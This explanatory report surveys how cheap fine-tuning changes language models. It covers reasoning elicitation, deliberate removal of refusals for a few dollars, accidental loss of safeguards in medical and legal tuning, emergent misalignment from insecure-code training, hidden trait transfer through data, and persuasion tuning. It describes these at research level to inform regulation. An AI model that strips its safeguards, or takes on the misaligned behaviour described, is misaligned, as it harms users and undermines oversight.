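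A skill such as long division depends on many weights working together. Someone can stop a model from dividing correctly by disturbing one part of this arrangement, or by making the model more likely to begin its answer differently. Adding the skill requires finding values for all of those weights that also work on numbers outside the training examples. Crude changes therefore tend to destroy ability. For example, developers shrink models by deleting weights or rounding their values, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect both methods to make a model worse, if anything.

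Removing a model's refusals is the easier kind of change, and the knowledge the model was refusing to share usually stays in its weights. The same is true when a developer tries to make a model forget dangerous information. If training has only stopped the model from producing that information, a little more training may bring it back.

Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that any rule that predicts a modification's effect from its size must also account for its direction. They think researchers will have to measure the relationship experimentally for each common fine-tuning method. The one-third rule doesn't distinguish between directions or between fine-tuning methods.

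### What cheap fine-tuning cannot supply

A few thousand examples cannot give a model a large body of knowledge that its pre-training left out. Suppose a company wants to add 8 billion tokens of medical text that the model has never seen, or about 8 billion bits at one bit per token. The 18 million numbers that Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3 could hold about 36 million bits, less than a two-hundredth of that. The model would not need to memorise every word, but the gap is wide. Thinking Machines found that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning once the dataset is too large for the added matrices. The model keeps learning past that point, but less efficiently.

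Reinforcement learning has a different limit. In the form most used for reasoning, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the software makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer is wrong, they all score the same, and the software has nothing to reinforce. Thinking Machines points out that a model that never earns a reward at the start learns nothing, so the trainer has to begin with problems the model sometimes solves, or show it worked solutions first.

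These limits are only partly reassuring, because adding knowledge takes a lot of compute for fine-tuning but little compared with the model's original training. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training such a model on 8 billion tokens of medical text, each seen once, would take about 0.04 percent of the compute used in its original training. A modifier can also teach a model to look facts up, which takes much less training than teaching it the facts.

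### Measuring the gain in compute

Researchers have tried to express the value of such improvements in the same unit that the laws use. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement without the modification. They calculate it in four steps:

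1. Measure how well a model trained with compute C performs on a test.
2. Measure how well it performs after the modification.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that an unmodified model would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, a model from 2023, shows how this works. Its developers took a base model trained with 1.5 × 10²² FLOP and fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth as much. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. On those tests, fine-tuning therefore improved the model at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. It brought no significant gain on translation, although one of the tools was a translation system.

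The table gives some of the results for methods that involve fine-tuning.

| What the fine-tuning taught | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser to answer questions | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% |
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% |
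| Following instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests | About 0.31% |
| Imitating a larger model's detailed explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% |
| Predicting carefully cleaned science and maths text | About 5 on science; over 67 on maths | About 10% |

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. The method in the table that used the most compute also involved the most new subject matter, which fits the idea that adding knowledge takes more compute than adding habits. Even that method used well under a third of the original compute.

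The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results, so many of the gains are lower bounds, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. Their survey also covers changes that involve no training, such as better prompts and software that lets a model work in steps. When they checked one prompting method on newer models, the gains were smaller. Each gain also applies only to the test used to measure it, whereas more pre-training tends to improve a model at almost everything.

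The figure of 3,900 for following instructions shows how easy the measure is to misread. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 often continued an instruction as if it were part of a document. Pre-training on more documents does little to fix that, which is why the compute needed to match the fine-tuned model comes out so high. The fine-tuned model had started to use its existing knowledge in the way people wanted, rather than acquiring thousands of times as much.

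Still, a modest gain would matter under the AI Act. If a model took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a modifier achieves a gain of 5 in some dangerous skill, the model's official compute figure would hardly change, but it would perform at that skill like a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

Developers find such improvements all the time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that each year's gains in the best models from larger training runs and better pre-training methods are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. Including improvements made after pre-training raises the figure to more than thirtyfold, which implies that these later improvements alone are worth a factor of about three a year. Both estimates are approximate.

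### Training models to reason

The clearest recent examples come from reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in preview in September 2024 without fully explaining how it had made the model. Many groups tried to reproduce o1, and some found that a capable ordinary model needed surprisingly little further training to become a reasoning model.

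Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to do this. They collected 59,029 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then chose 1,000 from a wide range of subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Finally, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, for five passes through these examples.

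The results below are percentages of correct answers. AIME is an American contest for strong high-school students, MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions. The s1 scores were measured without the inserted "Wait". DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger reasoning model, and its developer also used its outputs to fine-tune smaller models.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
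|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Well over 800,000 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

AIME has only 30 questions, so the gain from 26.7 to 50 percent is seven more correct answers. The model also improved on the two larger tests, so this was probably not luck.

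The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 25,000 chip-seconds. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of models, puts typical use in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent of a chip's maximum, here 989 trillion operations per second. That gives between 7 × 10¹⁸ and 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-weight model on all 18 trillion tokens, the original run took 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute share is therefore

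(7 × 10¹⁸ to 1.2 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (3.5 × 10²⁴) ≈ 2 to 4 millionths

Counting tokens instead gives a little over one millionth, since five passes through 4.7 million tokens come to 23.5 million. The chips were probably less busy than Epoch AI's range assumes. By any of these estimates, the run would have had to be at least 90,000 times larger to cross the one-third threshold. The calculation leaves out the compute behind the Gemini model that wrote the solutions, and the Commission's count would leave it out too.

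The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had 800 times as many examples and did considerably better on AIME. (Muennighoff and colleagues list its score as 58.3 instead of 72.6 in a later table, without explanation.) If its examples were as long as those for s1, one pass through them would be about 3.8 billion tokens, or 0.02 percent of Qwen's pre-training. The choice of examples and of teacher mattered too. The Qwen model scored only 36.7 percent on AIME when trained on 1,000 examples picked at random from the same pool, and 53.3 percent when trained on all 59,000, hardly more than with the chosen 1,000. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's for the same questions. The new version scored 50 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 26.7 percent for the first.

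Later work made the training even cheaper. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of LoRA research, describes a project called Tina that used LoRA and reinforcement learning to substantially improve the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion weights for about nine dollars.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a change could improve a model's reasoning. Their method takes the strongest patterns already present in each of the model's matrices and trains a few numbers that recombine them. The same numbers can be used for every matrix. Training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the average score of a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights on six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1 percent. Training all of its weights raised the average to 55.2 percent, so the 13 numbers gave about two-thirds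 of the full improvement.

The difference in compute was less extreme than the difference in file size, because the model still had to write and learn from about 200,000 answers (eight for each of 8,523 problems, in each of three passes). But even if every answer had run to the maximum length, this training would have taken less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used in pre-training.

Morris and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer trained numbers to get most of the benefit. In a 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, several of the methods worked only on models above a certain size. The strongest models may therefore be the easiest to change with a small modification, yet the one-third rule lets their modifiers use the most compute before crossing the threshold.

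### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers call it elicitation when a method brings out an ability that a model already has. Muennighoff and colleagues think this happened with s1. They suggest that the model had seen large amounts of reasoning in pre-training, and that the 1,000 examples "activated" its ability to reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes from the experiment that this ability was latent in the pre-trained weights.

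The quality of the training examples supports this view. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6 percent of the solutions in the set as correct, yet training on them improved the model. Examples with so many errors would be a poor way to teach mathematics, so the model presumably already knew the mathematics and picked up the habit of working at length and checking its steps. The 13-number experiment is even stronger evidence, because 26 bytes is too little space to store a method for solving contest problems.

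Most of these results come from Qwen models, whose pre-training included material that improves their mathematics, and this may explain some of the results. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed fewer trained numbers than Llama to reach any given score on a test of school mathematics problems, and mention that it may have been trained on similar problems before. They give the model's score before fine-tuning as 76 percent in one place and 88 percent in another, so training 13 numbers raised it by either about 15 points or less than 4. Thinking Machines used a Llama model in its main reinforcement learning experiments to avoid the effects of Qwen's pre-training, and still found that a LoRA of rank one matched full fine-tuning. The small size of the necessary change is therefore probably not peculiar to Qwen.

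Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds beyond elicitation. Morris and colleagues cite research by Rajani and others that found it generally amplifies the original model's abilities rather than adding new ones. There is some reason to expect this, because the method can only reinforce answers that the model already produces some of the time. But those answers change during training. Once the model reliably solves problems that it used to solve occasionally, it may begin to solve harder ones occasionally, and the trainer can then reinforce those. A long run could therefore end up far beyond anything the original model would have produced. The small experiments cannot settle the dispute, because they stop early and so provide little evidence about long runs like the one behind Cursor's Composer 2.

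To test whether fine-tuning added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable, researchers can give the original model many attempts at the same problem. If it finds the right answer once in a thousand tries and the fine-tuned model finds it half the time, fine-tuning has made an existing ability more reliable. If the original model never finds it, the ability is closer to being new. On AIME math problems, however, a rare correct answer may be a lucky guess, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a thousand random guesses would include one correct answer on average.

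In a related test, Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each question and took its most common answer, but it still scored below s1. So the fine-tuning did more than save the user from asking repeatedly. But the test does not show that the original model lacked the ability, because the most common answer can be wrong even when the right one is among the 64.

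The distinction matters less in assessing risk than it may seem. An ability that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use to a person who cannot tell which attempt succeeded. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 70 percent of the time completes the whole task in about 3 percent of attempts. If fine-tuning raises the figure for each step to 95 percent, the model completes the task about 60 percent of the time. Fine-tuning has then made the model much more useful for the task without teaching it any new step.

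## How fine-tuning removes or disturbs safeguards

Near the end of a model's training, the original provider usually teaches it to refuse harmful requests, using far less data than pre-training takes. Someone who later fine-tunes the model can undo that teaching on purpose, or weaken it by accident while training the model for medical or legal work. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer can also make a model behave badly on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

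### Removing refusals on purpose

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its own interface, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. To measure how fine-tuning affected safety, they collected 330 requests that the two companies' usage policies forbid, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

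Training on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent and cost less than 20 cents. OpenAI's screening of customers' training data did not prevent this. Ten examples also raised Llama's rate from 0.3 to 50 percent in five weight updates, and 50 or 100 examples raised it to about 80 percent. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had not just memorised a few forbidden answers.

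In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of Meta's 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200. Meta had used 368,640 chip-hours to pre-train the model, which would cost about $553,000 at the rental price the researchers assumed. It had also hired more than 350 people for just the first stage of safety training. With that training undone, the model refused 2 percent of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, down from 99 percent. Its scores on eight tests of general ability changed little, though most fell slightly.

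AdvBench is repetitive and leaves out many kinds of misuse, so Gade and colleagues also built a set of 783 requests. They wrote examples by hand and used GPT-4 to generate about ten similar requests from each. On AdvBench, they had only searched the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot". For the new set, they paid three people to judge the answers without knowing which model had written them. The modified model followed about 99.5 percent of the requests in most categories and 90 percent of those for hate speech.

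The cost soon fell. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports reducing the refusal rate of a model five times as large to about 1 percent for under $200. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports doing the same to Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one A100 chip, for less than $2.50. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations per second, so the run took no more than 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Pre-training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the earlier example of a model this size. The run therefore used at most about one eight-millionth of the pre-training compute, and would have had to be 2.5 million times larger to reach the one-third threshold.

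Later models have not proved much more resistant. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B and two Qwen2.5 models. After ordinary LoRA training on harmful data, Gemma complied with more than 70 percent of the harmful requests in three test sets, and the seven-billion-weight Qwen model complied with 72 to 79 percent. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model's safeguards broke down in the same way, although it was more capable to begin with. Microsoft researchers removed the safety behaviour of 15 language models with a single training prompt, according to SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find*.

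A lost refusal matters only if the model can do the harmful task. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, accounts for this by multiplying two figures:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about dangerous biology × share of harmful requests the model complies with

Suppose removing safeguards raises two models' compliance with harmful requests from 5 percent to 95 percent each. The weaker model answers 40 percent of the biology questions correctly, and the stronger one answers 80 percent. If a model's score is its compliance rate times its accuracy, the weaker model's score rises from 0.02 to 0.38 and the stronger one's from 0.04 to 0.76. Removing the same refusals adds twice as much to the stronger model's score.

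The measure is rough, because the questions have four answer choices, so random guessing gets about a quarter of them right, and because passing an exam is much easier than making a weapon. But it explains why an uncensored small model may be harmless in biology and still useful for other misuse, such as the CopyCop network's fake news articles.

### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets that contained nothing harmful. Both consist of everyday requests with helpful answers, and companies use data like this to make models better at following instructions. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, and one through Dolly raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent. Llama's rate rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent with Alpaca and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent with Dolly.

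With 330 test requests, figures like these have a margin of error of four or five points, so chance does not explain the increases. The results for single categories are less reliable because each is based on 30 requests. Still, results were worse for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the other categories in both models and with every dataset.

Newer models lose refusals in the same way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated the Dolly experiment on Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models, and all three became substantially more harmful. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning raised the average share of harmful answers from 1–5 percent to 19–31 percent.

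Many companies fine-tune a model for a particular field, and the results vary a lot. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models for one pass on harmless data from up to five fields. They then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven tests. The table gives the original rate in percent and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Original refusal rate | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
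|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

The refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on general instructions greatly reduced refusals in every model, while training on mathematics reduced them only slightly, if at all. Training on code removed most of one Llama model's refusals but left Qwen3's almost unchanged, so a modifier cannot tell from the subject of the data how far a model's refusal rate will fall.

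A modifier who tests only the new skill can easily miss the loss of safeguards. Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors to make a clinical assistant. Its score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 percent. But its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87 to 57.5 percent, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs.

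General safety tests can miss problems. When Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusals on general tests fell by only four points. But its refusal rate on requests designed to draw out illegal lending discrimination fell from 8.3 percent to zero, and the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent. These percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so the test probably had 24 requests. In that case, the model went from two refusals to none, which is weak evidence of a change, and from 16 biased answers to 23, which is stronger evidence. The model was also poor at judging loans before fine-tuning.

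Published medical models show similarly mixed results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two of them with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with eight billion weights and further, from 6.40 to 4.85, for the one with 32 billion. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medical models were less safe than their originals, but a fourth, UltraMedical, was consistently safer.

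Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's judgement in the field it is tuned for, which refusal tests do not measure. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3-8B and a medically fine-tuned version of it 40 pairs of medical cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details. The original model made biased judgements in 6 pairs and the fine-tuned version in 13. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten, but the fine-tuned version also did worse on every other safety measure in the study.

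Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the training data doesn't concern a sensitive field. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that strong refusals of harmful requests fell from an average of 42.6 percent to single digits after researchers trained models on 5,000 real exchanges between a booking service and its customers. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal data.

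### How far to trust the measurements

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found much smaller losses of safety. The study trained models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights on data from health care, law and finance, then tested them on 200 harmful requests. Among the models that started with safety training, compliance with these requests rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest average increase was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B trained on health data.

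One of the models at first seemed to lose its safeguards almost completely because the scoring software counted many of its refusals as compliance. The software searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model wrote them with a curly one. Paramkusham corrected the error, but other studies that search for stock phrases could contain similar errors.

Results also vary between runs that should be equivalent. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a Llama and a Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. Every set of runs made the model substantially more harmful. But one Llama model complied with 73 percent of harmful requests under one seed and 82 percent under another. A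 difference of a few points between two fine-tuned models may therefore be due to chance, and Seth and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

The choice of test can matter even more. After medical training, the Llama-3.1-8B model in the table refused 79.5 percent of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1 percent in AdvBench, and a developer could honestly report either figure. The evidence that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals is strong because many groups have found it with different models and tests, but the size of the loss measured in any one study is less reliable.

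### Why harmless data weakens refusals

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) summarises two common explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safeguards. The older one is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns something new tends to lose some of what it learned before, because both depend on the same weights. The newer one is that safety training is shallow and mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

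An answer that opens with "I cannot help with that" nearly always continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making such openings more likely after harmful requests, with little change to what the model would write later in the answer or to the knowledge behind it.

In most everyday training examples, the answer goes straight to the task. Fine-tuning on them makes the model more likely to open this way, and some of that change carries over to harmful requests. Suppose a model opens helpfully after 2 percent of harmful requests and refuses the other 98 percent. If fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a helpful opening by 20, the odds rise from 2:98 to 40:98, or 29 percent of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues measured a change of about this size in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

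An experiment by Fraser and colleagues fits this account. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the human-written answers with answers from the Llama model itself, then trained the model on those. It lost far less of its safety than it did with the original answers, and one pass through the Dolly questions even made it slightly safer. So most of the safety loss comes from learning answers that differ from the model's own in content or style, rather than from the process of fine-tuning itself. Forgetting would also explain this result, however, because a model that trains on its own answers has little new to learn.

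The amount of change in the weights does not explain the loss either. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small multilingual model on instructions raised its rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 percentage points. When the researchers instead changed the weights at random by the same amount, they detected no increase. A version trained to summarise news got better at summarising, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean still rose by 4.5 points, so general damage alone does not explain the rise.

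The direction of the change must matter, then, but researchers disagree about what makes it matter. Seth and colleagues cite work that locates safety in a small set of directions in the weights, which ordinary training overwrites, and other work that finds no clean separation between changes that affect safety and those that affect ability. If the two can be separated, a modifier can protect the safety directions and train everything else. Otherwise, protecting safety will sometimes leave the model with less of its new skill.

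### What a modifier can do during fine-tuning

The simplest precaution is to mix safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, into the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 5.5 percent originally and 31.8 percent after fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, the rate after training was 21.8 percent. Adding more soon stopped helping, as the rate was 19.7 percent with 500 examples and 22.1 percent with 1,000.

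Safety examples also reduced the effect of deliberately harmful data. When Qi and colleagues trained the model on 100 harmful examples and 100 safety examples, its harmfulness rate was 23 percent, compared with 91.8 percent without the safety examples. A company that sells fine-tuning could add safety examples to every customer's data, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave them out.

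In Paramkusham's experiments, by contrast, mixing in safety data raised the models' compliance with harmful requests by an average of 9.6 percentage points, and by 45 points in the worst case. The data consisted of replies that people had preferred in an earlier study. Many of these are ordinary helpful answers, which may be why the models learned so little about refusing from them. Model size may also explain the different result, since Paramkusham's models were much smaller than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

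Other methods change the training itself. SafeGrad, one of those that Seth and colleagues tested, removes the part of each weight update that would push the model away from its safety training. Llama-3.1-8B refused 51.9 percent of harmful requests after ordinary training on legal text, and 93.6 percent after training with a method of this kind. It also scored ten points higher on a law exam. But the original model refused only 80.3 percent, so the higher average could mean either that the model became safer or that it refuses too much. Several rival methods hardly worked.

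A modifier can also repair a model afterwards. Seth and colleagues partly restored the clinical assistant's safeguards by adjusting its weights, which took about four seconds and no further training, and raised its refusal rate on HarmBench from 57.5 to 72 percent. But another repair, applied at full strength, lowered the refusal rate to 13.5 percent and the medical exam score to 20.7 percent, which is worse than guessing. *HyperSafe* reports better results from a small additional network that runs while the model is answering. The network cut harmful answers to below 1 percent on all 12 datasets and changed accuracy on the models' tasks by no more than one point.

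All of these methods depend on whoever modifies the model wanting to keep the safeguards and thinking to check them. Checking takes little effort compared with most fine-tuning projects, since it means running a few hundred harmful requests through the model before and after training. It is most useful when some of those requests come from the field where people will use the model.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

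In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on answers that contained insecure code, meaning code with flaws that an attacker could exploit. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that the models learned to write insecure code and also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba.

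Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect, so training on code did not cause it, and nor did the security flaws in themselves. The models apparently learned something general from the difference between helping a user by supplying flawed code for a lesson and harming one by slipping flaws into a program they mean to use.

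A model with emergent misalignment may give a harmful answer to an innocent question, whereas an uncensored model, which has merely lost its refusals, gives harmful help when someone asks for it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the two as distinct failures. A test that only counts refusals could miss emergent misalignment.

Later experiments produced the effect with other kinds of data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the effect appears across model families and sizes, and that even a single LoRA adapter of rank one, the smallest possible, can produce it.

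These rates depend heavily on the questions and on the judge. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varies a lot between questions, so a different set of questions would give a different percentage. Judges can also score confusion as ill will. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a narrowly trained model described an unrelated picture as a skydiving scene, and the automatic judge gave this answer a misalignment score of 95. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore recommends comparing each modified model with one trained on similar harmless data, and measuring coherence and ability separately.

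### What happens inside the model

The best evidence about the cause comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the original model's activations that they associate with a persona, or character. They then repeated the narrow fine-tuning while removing those directions from the activations at every step.

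This intervention reduced the share of the fine-tuned model's answers that were misaligned from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent, so the effect depended on which directions were removed. Adding the directions targeted by the intervention to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning, also made that model misaligned, and adding them more strongly made the misalignment worse.

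These results suggest that narrow training mostly strengthens something the model already has. Pre-training data contains plenty of writing by and about malicious people, and a model has to represent such characters to predict what they would write. Making one of these characters more prominent is a simple change that fits thousands of examples of insecure code, which would explain why such a small adapter is enough. Similarly, 1,000 examples activated a Qwen model's ability to reason.

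*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as still contested and cites evidence that different fine-tuning datasets produce different kinds of misalignment, which a single set of directions might not explain.

Reversing the effect afterwards has been harder than blocking it. One method is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it is answering. In the Llama-3.3-70B model trained on financial data, steering towards honesty cut misaligned answers from 40.7 percent to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent, depending on the method. It also raised the honesty score above that of the original model, so it corrected dishonesty much better than the other symptoms. Further training on harmless data also helped only partly in the vision-language model. In one example,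 the retrained model gave a judgemental, stereotyped description in place of the imaginary skydivers, and the misalignment score fell from 95 to 55.

### Why this is the hardest change to foresee

Someone who removes a model's refusals knows what the result will be. A company that trains a model on medical conversations may weaken the model's safeguards without intending to, but research since 2023 has given the company reason to check. With emergent misalignment, neither the modifier nor the original provider intends the harm, and before 2025 neither had much reason to expect it. A modifier who now knows that it can happen may still not know which datasets will cause it.

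Suppose a financial firm fine-tunes a model on its advisers' old messages, unaware that many of the messages pushed clients into unsuitable investments. The firm would probably test whether the model gives good financial advice, and might find that it recommends too much risk. The firm would have little reason to test it on medicine or politics. The original provider might never learn that the messages existed.

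Inspecting the training data may not reveal the problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They deleted every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned, even though a person reading them would have found nothing wrong. Developers often train models on other models' output.

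Zhang and colleagues found that the original models' activations on each test question, recorded before any narrow training, partly predicted how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. A provider might use this to decide which questions to test first, but would presumably need results from models that had already become misaligned to learn what to look for. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broader harm. They found no run that learned the task equally well and stayed clearly better aligned.

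## Fine-tuning for persuasion, disinformation and deepfakes

An uncensored model will write propaganda on request, but being uncensored doesn't make it more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults that tested whether further training can. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

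The researchers paid people to take part and assigned them a topic, which made persuasion easier than it would be outside the study. But participants could leave after two exchanges without losing money, and on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41 percent more than a 200-word message the model had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

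### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning. They chose conversations from the first experiment in which a participant's opinion had moved further than their background and earlier views would predict. They then trained two open-weight Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion weights, on 9,270 of these conversations. The fine-tuned models were only 0.3 points more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain may have been small because a large shift often depends more on the person than on what the chatbot wrote, so the examples taught the models little about how to persuade people.

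Using a second model to choose the replies worked better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move by the end. This made it a reward model, which scores another model's outputs. At each turn of a new conversation, Llama wrote 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the two Llama models' average persuasive effect of 7.3 points.

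For the smaller Llama model, the effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the third experiment. By the estimates Hackenburg and colleagues used, GPT-4o took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, some fifty times as much as the small Llama model. So a model far below the AI Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk was about as good at changing political opinions as one well above it.

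The reward model did not change Llama's weights, however. Llama could already write the more persuasive replies, and the reward model selected them. Someone could use the same scores for reinforcement learning, which would change the weights to make persuasive replies more likely, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

The reward model also had a much smaller effect on the commercial models, adding an average of 0.6 points to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Their developers had already trained them heavily, which may have made their replies more alike and given the reward model less to choose from.

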